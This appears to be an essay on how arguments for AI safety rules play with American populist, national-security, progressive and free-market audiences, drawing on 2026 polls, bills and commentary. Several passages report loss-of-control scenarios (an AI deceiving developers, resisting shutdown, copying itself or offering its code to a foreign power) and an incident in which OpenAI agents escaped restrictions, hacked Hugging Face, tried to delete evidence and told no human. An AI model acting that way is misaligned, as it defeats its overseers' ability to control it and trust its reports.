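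Bannon wants Trump to act by executive order because legislation would take too long, according to Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*. An order may be faster, but it fits poorly with Bannon's principle because it bypasses the elected legislature. The next president could also cancel it. Bannon also wants to cut China off from American AI before Washington turns to domestic rules.

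Other Republicans understand self-government as leaving decisions to the states. Hawley said that conservatives who backed the ban on state AI laws were out to destroy federalism "all in the name of Big Tech". Representative Clay Higgins told NOTUS that the states were an "appropriate sort of petri dish" for AI. But federalism is a weak argument for preventing catastrophe. Letting states experiment works well when a bad result stays in one state, and the effects of an uncontrollable AI would spread to others.

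### The replies of the pro-industry right

These arguments compete with others inside Trump's coalition. In January 2026 a White House correspondent told Steve Bannon that four groups were seeking the president's attention (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). One, led by Marc Andreessen, wanted faster development, and the other three had united against it. But Axios reported in May that most people in the White House still favoured light regulation.

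Andreessen denies that the danger is real. His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, a phrase Hawley mocked in his speech, argues that AI is software people build, own and control, so fearing that it will decide to kill them is a category error. But he assumes that whoever builds a system controls it, which is the point in dispute. Stokes, a Christian who co-founded an AI company, doubts that superintelligence is coming and compares Bannon's talk of summoning a demon to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire. That dismissal had become harder to sustain by September 2026 because, according to Shepard and Birnbaum, Silicon Valley researchers were themselves warning that the most advanced systems were increasingly likely to escape human control.

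A second reply is that regulation entrenches the largest companies. In the same essay Andreessen divided supporters of AI regulation into sincere believers and executives who would profit if rules kept out new competitors. David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Stokes agrees that the big developers warn of danger partly to win rules that favour them. The argument is a shrewd one for populist audiences because it turns their distrust of elites against regulation.

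Anthropic's gift to Public First Action makes the accusation easier to believe, but Microsoft and Meta wanted Congress to block state AI laws, which they would be unlikely to want if they expected those laws to protect them. Lawmakers can also limit the rules to large developers, as the June 2026 House draft does. Even if the accusation is correct, the warnings could still be true.

Political bias is a harder subject for populists, since they complain about it as well. Stokes argues that a few young, secular engineers decide what values a model learns, and recalls that Google's Gemini wouldn't draw white people when it came out. Trump's December 2025 order extended the complaint to regulation by suggesting that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. The complaint is a good reason not to let a regulator judge a model's opinions, but it doesn't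 count against testing whether the model can help someone make a bioweapon. Officials could still stretch a power to approve models into control over their answers, and Trump's allies would be giving that power to future Democratic presidents too.

The remaining reply concerns growth. The newsletter Faster, Please! called Hawley's conference speech "thoroughly Down Wing", meaning hostile to technological progress, and accused him of treating AI as a plot against workers. Trump's team expects AI to create "a lot" of new jobs. These replies directly address Hawley's predictions about truckers, though he could still say that a new job in another city does little to help a 55-year-old man. They don't address Miller's first argument, because people must survive to benefit from growth.

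Stokes also checks some of the populists' facts, and his most damaging objection is to their claims about water. Bannon tells reporters that AI is draining the country's aquifers. Stokes estimates that American data centres of all kinds use about 0.2% of the nation's fresh water, and that golf courses use roughly 30 times as much. A data centre could still strain the supply of a dry county, but a campaigner who repeats the national claim gives opponents an easy reason to doubt the rest of the warning.

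### How Republican voters divide

Trump's voters are less hostile to regulation than his policies suggest. POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* reports a May 2026 poll in which only 13% of them wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles that companies would work out for themselves. That combined figure exaggerates their agreement, since an AI company could easily accept broad principles. Trump's voters split evenly, at 42% each, on whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks.

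The poll also separated Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement from those who don't:

| | MAGA Trump voters | Other Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 42% | 51% |
| Safe, well-regulated AI matters more, even if China develops faster | 42% | 54% |
| The administration has done enough to ensure that the US leads on AI | 55% | 43% |

On all three questions, the MAGA base is closer to the White House than Trump's other voters are, even though Bannon and the signatories of the May letter claim to speak for that base. Other polls show a similar pattern. Fox News found that 57% of MAGA Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 53% of all Republicans and 43% of all voters. Axios (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans in a May 2026 Harris poll said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, and suggested that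 Trump's enthusiasm might be reassuring some of them.

States' rights may also appeal less to these voters than Republican politicians assume. In the POLITICO poll, 59% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI, while 24% preferred the states. In a poll by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, cited by NOTUS, more than 40% of Trump voters opposed blocking state AI laws. The two results are compatible because a person can prefer a federal law and still object to blocking state laws before a federal one exists.

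Support is highest when the question assumes a danger. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), commissioned by a group that favours regulation, asked Republican voters to suppose that national security experts had found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat in a new AI system. Some 81% said the government should have the power to delay its release. In a real dispute, the developer would probably deny that the threat was serious, so the figure is better evidence of voters' trust in such experts than of their views on AI.

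Many Republicans have no settled view of Trump's handling of AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Most of the difference came from the 42% who weren't sure, while 18% disapproved. When asked whether they cared more about safety or innovation in AI, 73% of them chose safety and 18% chose innovation. The question didn't define safety, so some may have been thinking of the chatbots their children use and others of an AI that nobody can switch off.

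## Warnings in national-security terms

Bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, two of the dangers in the Humans First letter, are national-security threats that a campaigner can warn about without mentioning faith, family or the working man. The frame suits conservatives who dislike regulation but accept a strong state on defence. However, it can lead to opposite conclusions, because someone who mainly fears a rival's AI has a reason to want America to build faster, while someone who fears any uncontrolled AI has a reason to want it to build more carefully.

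### Weapons and loss of control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe both kinds of danger. Some analysts fear that AI will help governments or terrorists invent biological weapons. Others imagine an AI that could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. Even a mistaken fear could start a war, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent may strike first in a crisis.

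The argument about losing control of AI starts with training, which rewards a system for what it does, whatever its reasons. A system can therefore behave well while pursuing aims its developers never intended. Power, resources and survival would help it achieve almost any aim, so it would have a reason to deceive its developers and stop them from switching it off, even if it hated no one. It might copy itself across the internet or, in a scenario that Rendall and colleagues take from the researcher Lukas Gloor, send its code to a foreign government and offer to help that government dominate the world. Gloor's scenario resembles a familiar security worry, the defector who takes secrets abroad.

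Campaigners can already cite a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a report on it in August 2026, and Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The agents belonged to an American company, so beating China in the AI race would not have prevented the incident.

Misuse is probably the easier danger to explain. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the results, said they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. A warning about weapons appeals to a fear listeners already have, but it also makes it easy for them to conclude that the right people should get the AI first.

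### The argument for speed

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States must compete fiercely to stay ahead in AI because, as Rendall and colleagues summarise him, superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. With a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" some of it by pausing development to work on safety, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

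Other proponents say less about safety. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches human abilities. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

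Aschenbrenner's argument deserves the most attention from people worried about catastrophe, because he accepts that AI could escape control. But it works only if the US lead over China lasts longer than the safety work takes. If the United States were six months ahead and needed two years to make its system controllable (both figures are invented), it could pause for six months, but would then have to either let China pass it or carry on with a system it couldn't control.

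The government would also have to choose to use its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that China might attack before America reached superintelligence, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Conservatives who complain about "unelected elites" should find this last danger especially troubling.

It's also unclear whether China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in light rules. But China's public behaviour is weak evidence about what it may be doing in secret. Even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if America races on the assumption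 that it is.

### The argument for restraint

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a state that loses control of its AI while rushing for military dominance endangers every other state. On this view, a careless American laboratory is as dangerous to Americans as a careless Chinese one.

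A state that kept control of a highly capable AI would threaten its rivals too, so they would have reason to sabotage the project in either case. They might secretly degrade the system's training or physically damage its infrastructure. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it could be stable, because a government that expected sabotage would have little to gain from rushing.

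The threat can deter only if rivals can see the rush coming and stop it. AI is harder to count than missiles, and Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. A government might still do it if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and a policy meant to prevent one catastrophe could then cause another.

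A treaty would replace the threats with inspections. Proposals range from a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI to an international monopoly on building it, like the one the Baruch Plan proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Governments would have to accept intrusive monitoring, and better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The prospect of better algorithms is a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a temporary one that gives researchers time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that joint safety research might succeed where a treaty fails, and would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it.

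The public may be less of an obstacle to a treaty than governments are. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries, including China and the United States, evaluated sets of rules with varying features. On average they preferred international to national regulation, and in every country they preferred safety to innovation. General support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, though the Chinese government does not have to follow public opinion.

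Export controls on advanced chips slow China down, which gives America time either to pull further ahead or to work more carefully. A listener who supports the controls may therefore still want to race. American policy has also been inconsistent, since the government has allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

### The September 2026 poll

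The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online about part of this dispute for POLITICO from September 13 to 15, 2026. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. AI's dangers were unusually prominent in the news at the time because Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called on AI companies to slow down together, with the support of Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. POLITICO described these groups, 63% in total, as seeing a "real possibility". People who call the risk "moderate" may not be very worried, and excluding them leaves 37%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified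 of AI* (Landymore, 2026). About half of respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

| | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| AI is "good enough", so pause development to reduce risks | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue, because advanced AI could bring large benefits | 31% | 28% | 40% |

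Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to think destruction almost certain, but they differed more over what to do about it. Harris voters preferred a pause by 30 points and Trump voters by four, a lead small enough that it could be due to chance in a subgroup. Among Trump voters, 60% saw a moderate or greater risk but only 44% chose a pause, so at least 16% saw that risk without choosing a pause.

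The options in the table weigh risks against benefits and don't mention other countries. POLITICO also asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that respondents were split on that question and that Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

The poll cannot fully support Goddard's headline. Trump voters may resist a slowdown for other reasons, including the president's own opposition, which *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) attributes to his concern about China. Trump voters are also not united behind the race, since many of them put safety ahead of beating China in POLITICO's May poll.

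### Where the parties agree and differ

Three other American surveys from 2026 help show where the disagreement lies. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a survey from June. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

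| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation should put protecting the public before innovation (Balara) | 83% | 77% |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 34% | 54% |
| The US should coordinate with other countries on AI, not act alone (Balara) | About 60% | About 40% |

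Republicans and Democrats nearly agree about safety but differ by about 20 points over speed, leadership and working with other countries. The question about speed doesn't mention China, so rivalry with China can't fully explain the differences unless Republicans already think of it when they hear about slowing down. Labow also found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults called that extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

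Many Americans also doubt that their country has a lead to protect. Pew Research Center found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Even among Republicans, 30% chose China and 17% chose the United States. Trump insists that America is leading, but people who disagree may hear a warning about China as a reason to catch up. Aschenbrenner's proposal to use part of the lead to work on safety will make little sense to them.

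### Raising China to win conservative support

Groups that want lighter AI rules have already tried mentioning China in poll questions. In June 2024 America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling effort, told people that slowing American AI could make the Chinese Communist Party the world leader in it, then asked whether China or rapid AI development was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Republicans chose China by 47% to 35%, while Democrats chose rapid development by 41% to 37%. About a third of Republicans considered rapid development the greater risk even though the wording implied that slowing down would help China.

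The industry group TechNet (2025) found that 62% agreed that making it easy for startups and small businesses to develop AI was important to avoid "being overtaken by China". This is a weak argument against safety rules for the largest developers, because the statement was about small firms. The swing among California's Alarmed Populists when the survey added "before China does" is a better measure of China's effect. Alarmed Populists are mostly Democrats, so the phrase can sway people other than conservatives.

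A campaigner who mentions China to persuade conservatives to support safety rules is therefore taking a considerable risk for an uncertain gain. Most Trump voters already think that AI could destroy humanity, and most Republicans already prefer safety to innovation. Mentioning China gives them no further reason to hold either view, and it reminds them why many of them hesitate to slow down. The size of this effect is unknown because none of these surveys randomly assigned people to hear a safety warning with or without a mention of China.

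The security frame works without invoking a race. A campaigner can present control as part of national strength by saying that an AI its own makers can't control is no use to America against anybody. Opponents will still raise the industry's question about China, and the answer depends on the policy. Testing before release needn't delay America much, and stronger protection against theft would help it keep whatever lead it has.

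A pause is harder to defend, because one that binds only American companies could let China overtake them. The campaigner would have to propose binding China too and explain how inspectors would catch cheating. In a Fox News poll, six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act alone on AI. But the question was about coordinating with other countries in general, so some of them might accept an agreement meant mainly to stop China.

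## Warnings in progressive and anti-corporate terms

Progressives who warn about AI talk less about China and more about the companies. They mainly argue that a few firms and their owners are putting everyone at risk without their consent, while the owners collect the profits and the political power. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an April 2026 Wall Street Journal op-ed, Bernie Sanders objected to billionaires rushing ahead "without democratic input or accountability" and said the industry had already spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting.

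An example with invented numbers illustrates the economic reasoning behind the complaint. A company expects to earn $100 billion from a new AI system that has a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, five times the profit, so the public would be better off without the system. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If this one is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and its shareholders should want to go ahead. The reasoning is weaker for extinction, since the shareholders would die too. Even so, only they get rich if things go well, and each may believe that a rival would build the system anyway.

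Distrust of the companies extends well beyond the left. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, surveyed 2,257 likely voters in November 2025 for its *National AI Toplines* (2025):

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust AI companies to give safety enough priority | 78% | 58% |
| Large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | 81% | 74% |
| Developers should have to meet national safety standards before release | 87% | 82% |
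| More worried that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 71% | 62% |
| More worried that government will regulate business too little than too much | 65% | 25% |

The parties are 40 points apart on regulating business in general and nine points apart on regulating AI. Some of the wording favored the group's cause, since the question about influence allowed only "too much" or "not enough" as answers. People can also agree that the companies are too powerful without being moved by that argument, and messages about inequality have done poorly in tests against other wordings.

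### From jobs to loss of control

Sanders built his April op-ed around a repeated question that began "How can we rush forward when". He asked it about jobs, teenagers' artificial companions, surveillance, deepfakes, and data centres' use of electricity and water before turning to the danger to the human race. *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, his late 2025 piece in the Guardian, followed nearly the same order. It began by asking who should be in charge of the change to an AI world and ended with HAL, the computer that rebels against its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

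Sanders connects these harms through the few owners who make the decisions behind all of them. The harms don't cause one another, so an AI that takes an accountant's job is no more likely to escape control because of it. A reader can therefore accept the complaint about owners, care only about jobs, and ignore the last item on the list.

*Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) opens with messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the hacking incident involving Hugging Face, such as "We should obey collective". More than 1,000 agents had got around the company's restrictions and reached the internet. Some tried to delete the evidence, and none told a human. The messages are vivid, but the agents' conduct is better evidence, because a system trained on human writing can produce such messages without meaning anything by them.

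Sanders then argued that if the companies' own leaders admit they are losing control, it is "irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward". This connects corporate power to catastrophe more closely than the list did, because the firm that can't control its current system also decides whether to build the next one. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported that he had already written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August to remind them of earlier promises to pause if their systems became too risky to control. His office later said that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model the week before the letter, but that is much less than stopping development.

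Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, then proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place, and efforts to reach international agreements. People who broke the law could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Casar's complaint that the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck" presents the bill as ordinary consumer protection.

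*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, could ban more than superintelligence. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would call a system that only matches human performance human-level, and developers are much closer to building one than to building superintelligence.

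Anti-corporate reasoning doesn't by itself require a ban, because if the problem is that billionaires own AI, the public could own it instead. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders also proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. That would share some of the wealth, but it would also give voters a financial reason to want the companies to grow. A publicly owned system could also escape control as easily as a private one.

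On December 2, 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reported beforehand that Sanders would cite extinction warnings from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", as quoted by Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. As Gioino points out, the speech had no legal effect because only the president can declare an emergency, and the bill had not moved since going to a Senate committee in September.

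Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, but the party isn't united behind it. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, instead joined a Republican in introducing the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, contrasted it with the Sanders bill because the act's guidelines for deploying AI agents would be voluntary.

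### Unions and data centres

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, makes a similar argument based on consent. On December 1, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks" and a ban on AI that improves itself. She wrote that no company should "determine unilaterally how much risk humanity must accept". She also worried that the collapse of an AI investment bubble could damage her members' pensions. Her union works with technology companies to train teachers to use AI, so opponents can't easily dismiss her as hostile to the technology.

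Unions disagree about whether to pause the construction of AI data centres. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a bill to stop construction until Congress passes safeguards. In *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, Arria (2026) lists nurses, professors and flight attendants among the unions in favour, but he also quotes a Politico headline, "Voters fear AI. Unions want the jobs." Unions whose members build data centres have more to lose from a pause, and a construction worker may hear a warning about catastrophe as a threat to his wages.

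Data centres give progressives a local issue that voters already care about. Voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them in the November midterms, according to Giella. Workers Vanguard's *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), an article in a far-left newspaper, attributes the opposition partly to people's sense that they are not in control. Many of them can't influence what OpenAI builds, but they can go to a town meeting. If that is right, some of the anger about data centres is already anger about AI. The rest may be easy to resolve, since a company can pay for its own power station and keep local bills down without limiting the AI it trains there.

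### The charge of marketing and distraction

Many people on the left reject the warning about extinction. Leigh Phillips, who takes the danger seriously, collected their objections in "AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk" (2026), an article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. The scholar Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people selling it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply the idea to AI in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which treats existential risk as a scam and AI as elaborate autocomplete that invents citations. Richard Seymour, a British socialist author, calls the warnings a "PR game". Nathan Robinson, a left-wing magazine publisher, asks how AI would cause extinction, and whether a robot is supposed to set up a secret laboratory.

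The objection is strongest when these points are combined. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful that product is. Many of the same investors and executives promised that cryptocurrency and the metaverse would change everything. Meanwhile, surveillance, data theft and appalling conditions for data workers in poorer countries are already harming identifiable people. Campaigners and legislators have limited time, and working on a speculative disaster leaves them less of it to help those people.

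World Socialist Web Site's *Behind the “A.I. Catastrophe” stampede* (2026) calls the warning about AI genuine but accuses the campaign of using it to serve "American imperialism". The criticism is fair when warnings end in a call to race China. It fits Sanders less well, since he wrote that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be "humanity's problem", not an American or Chinese one. His data-centre bill would, however, ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without adequate safeguards.

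Phillips replies with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf eventually comes. He concedes that the industry has exaggerated before but argues that people should revise their views when the facts change. The main new fact was the OpenAI incident. Bender and Hanna may be right that the agents understood nothing, but the agents still broke into another company's computers. Researchers have also already used AI to create new viruses, and a person could do the laboratory work that Robinson imagines a robot doing, which at least partly answers his question.

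The marketing theory also does not easily explain warnings from people who gave something up to make them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about how likely the dangers are.

Sanders makes the problem harder by relying on the executives he attacks. He names Elon Musk among the billionaires using AI to enlarge their wealth and power, then cites Musk's warning that humans will probably not be in control in ten years. Admissions usually persuade because they hurt the person making them, but a listener who believes the marketing theory thinks the executives benefit from these. A campaigner speaking to that listener would do better to begin with the hacked company or with Coxon.

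### One set of rules for both concerns

Another reply to the charge of distraction is that the same laws would help with present and future harms, so nobody has to choose between them. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez took this approach in their March bill. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026) says the safeguards must stop companies from releasing products that threaten people's health, privacy and civil rights and "the future of humanity". Weingarten's union already asks AI companies that want a place in classrooms to make binding, independently certified commitments on safety and student data, and she wants the same for the most advanced systems.

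The argument is largely right about testing. An inspector with a legal right to examine a system before release could check whether it discriminates against job applicants and whether it resists being switched off. The two checks need different methods, but for both the inspector needs access, independence and the power to delay a release. The rules would also have to cover development, because OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own testing, when a law about released products would not have applied.

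Liability, the duty to pay for harm, covers less of the common ground. It gives a company good reason to prevent unfair insurance decisions and database theft. In the invented example above, though, the company could pay at most $1 trillion of a $50 trillion loss, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. A legislature could require insurance, which would help with large disasters but not the largest. Neither testing nor liability does much about unemployment or rising electricity prices, since a system can cause both while working exactly as intended.

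### The experiment on AI's environmental impact

Many progressives already worry about AI's energy use. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found 72% of Americans at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, including 41% who were very or extremely concerned. A campaigner might hope to start from that worry and then raise the risk of an AI catastrophe.

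In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested the effects of such messages in a preregistered experiment. They analysed answers from 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. A control group read nothing. Others read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with good policies. The rest read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. The researchers attributed each text to a scientist for some readers and to a news report for others, which made almost no difference.

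Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the change from the control group:

| | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will affect the environment well | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Belief that AI will affect humanity well | +1.8 (could be chance) | −10.5 |
| Planned use of chatbots | −0.6 (could be chance) | −9.3 |

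Beliefs about the environment moved a long way, but support for regulation moved less than a fifth as far after the negative text. The control group already favoured regulation, averaging about 42. The result for regulation is also fragile, because it would have narrowly missed the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test because they had predicted the direction of the effect. They measured everything straight after the reading, so the effects may not have lasted. A company can also easily answer the energy argument with the text about buildings.

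The participants may have been unusually friendly to AI. People in the control group were slightly inclined to think AI would help the environment, whereas AP-NORC found Americans nearly twice as likely to expect harm as help. The researchers' list of survey questions includes none about party or ideology, so the results can't show whether the negative text works better on progressives.

The 10.5-point drop on AI's effect on humanity is the closest evidence that worry about energy spreads to larger fears, and it counts somewhat against the idea that each concern about AI pushes out the others. But people who had just read about a threat to the climate may have expected a hotter planet to be bad for humanity. Nobody appears to have tested whether a message about energy or water makes people think AI is more likely to escape control, or makes them want a pause on advanced systems. The registered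 plan for a second experiment, *Perceptions of AI and the Environment*, was to tell people about water shortages near data centres or the energy that AI tasks use, then measure their attitudes to AI tools and their use of them.

Concern about AI's electricity use may do little to make people worry about controlling AI. Engineers can reduce the electricity an AI system needs without making it easier to control, and lower running costs would let companies run more copies of it. A voter who became interested in AI because of energy bills might see the lower electricity use as good news.

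## The case for AI safety rules in free-market terms

A libertarian can accept that AI companies are risking other people's lives and still oppose Sanders's proposed federal agency to regulate them. Free-market writers doubt that officials would know enough to write good rules or would use their power only for safety. They have the same doubts about most regulators, and a more frightening description of AI may only make them more reluctant to let officials control it.

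### Why free-market writers resist AI rules

One concern is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally seek regulation for their own benefit. Sacks accused Anthropic of doing this, but Stigler's followers would expect it of any industry, even one with sincere executives.

Another doubt is the knowledge problem. Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that prices bring it together better than any planner could. Writers on AI apply similar reasoning to safety standards. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks what a ban on self-improving AI would prohibit, and whether it would cover a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training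 process. He also asks who would decide that a model is safe enough to help build its successor.

Lorica would rather apply existing laws to AI in each industry. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, similarly argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at the leading developers. Regulating by industry works well for a bank's lending software, because banks already have a regulator, but less well for an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents, which no bank or hospital was using yet.

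The knowledge problem also affects the companies, since they don't know how to make a very capable AI reliably safe. Prices can't supply that knowledge, because nobody buys or sells the chance that an AI will escape control. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to the developers.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, adds that delay does harm. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he points out that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and waiting for approval uses up some of that time. Delay also keeps new tools from people who could use them for defence and denies developers the experience they need to improve their safeguards. Learning from experience is sound when mistakes are recoverable, but it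 offers little protection if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe.

Ball worries most about power. If officials decide who may use the strongest AI, he expects access to go to people and institutions that are already powerful, including the federal government, which he considers incompatible with a democratic republic. The same objection applies to a company that keeps its best model for itself, so it is a reason for outside scrutiny of AI companies as well as limits on the state.

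### Harm to third parties

Free-market thinkers have long accepted some rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek conceded that factory smoke harms people who have no dealings with the factory, and that prices don't reflect this harm. Economists call such harm an externality. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme case, because most of its victims would never have agreed to the risk or been paid for taking it.

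This argument lets a campaigner defend AI rules as protection for people's lives and property, without asking a libertarian to distrust profit. But it doesn't establish how large the danger is, and the size matters. Few libertarians would ban driving, even though every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without their consent. A listener who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is negligible can accept the principle and see no reason to apply it. Someone who takes the danger seriously may still prefer courts to a regulator.

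### Liability and insurance

Under a liability rule, a company pays for the harm it causes and decides how to prevent it. No official has to know how to build a safe AI, and nobody needs a licence. Insurers can help by charging careless companies more. This deals with the knowledge problem well as long as the company can pay for the damage.

Suppose a company spends x on safety, that p(x) is the chance of a disaster given that spending, that H is the harm and that A is everything the company owns. The public is best off when the company keeps the first of these sums as low as possible, but the company has reason to minimise the second:

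Cost to everyone = x + p(x) × H

Cost to the company = x + p(x) × (H or A, whichever is smaller)

The two sums are the same until the harm exceeds what the company owns. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to prevent further damage. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

The invented company from the progressive argument is worth $1 trillion and runs a 1% risk of doing $50 trillion of damage. A $20 billion safety measure would halve that risk. It would save the public an expected $250 billion (0.5% of $50 trillion), far more than its price, but would save the company only $5 billion (0.5% of $1 trillion), so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

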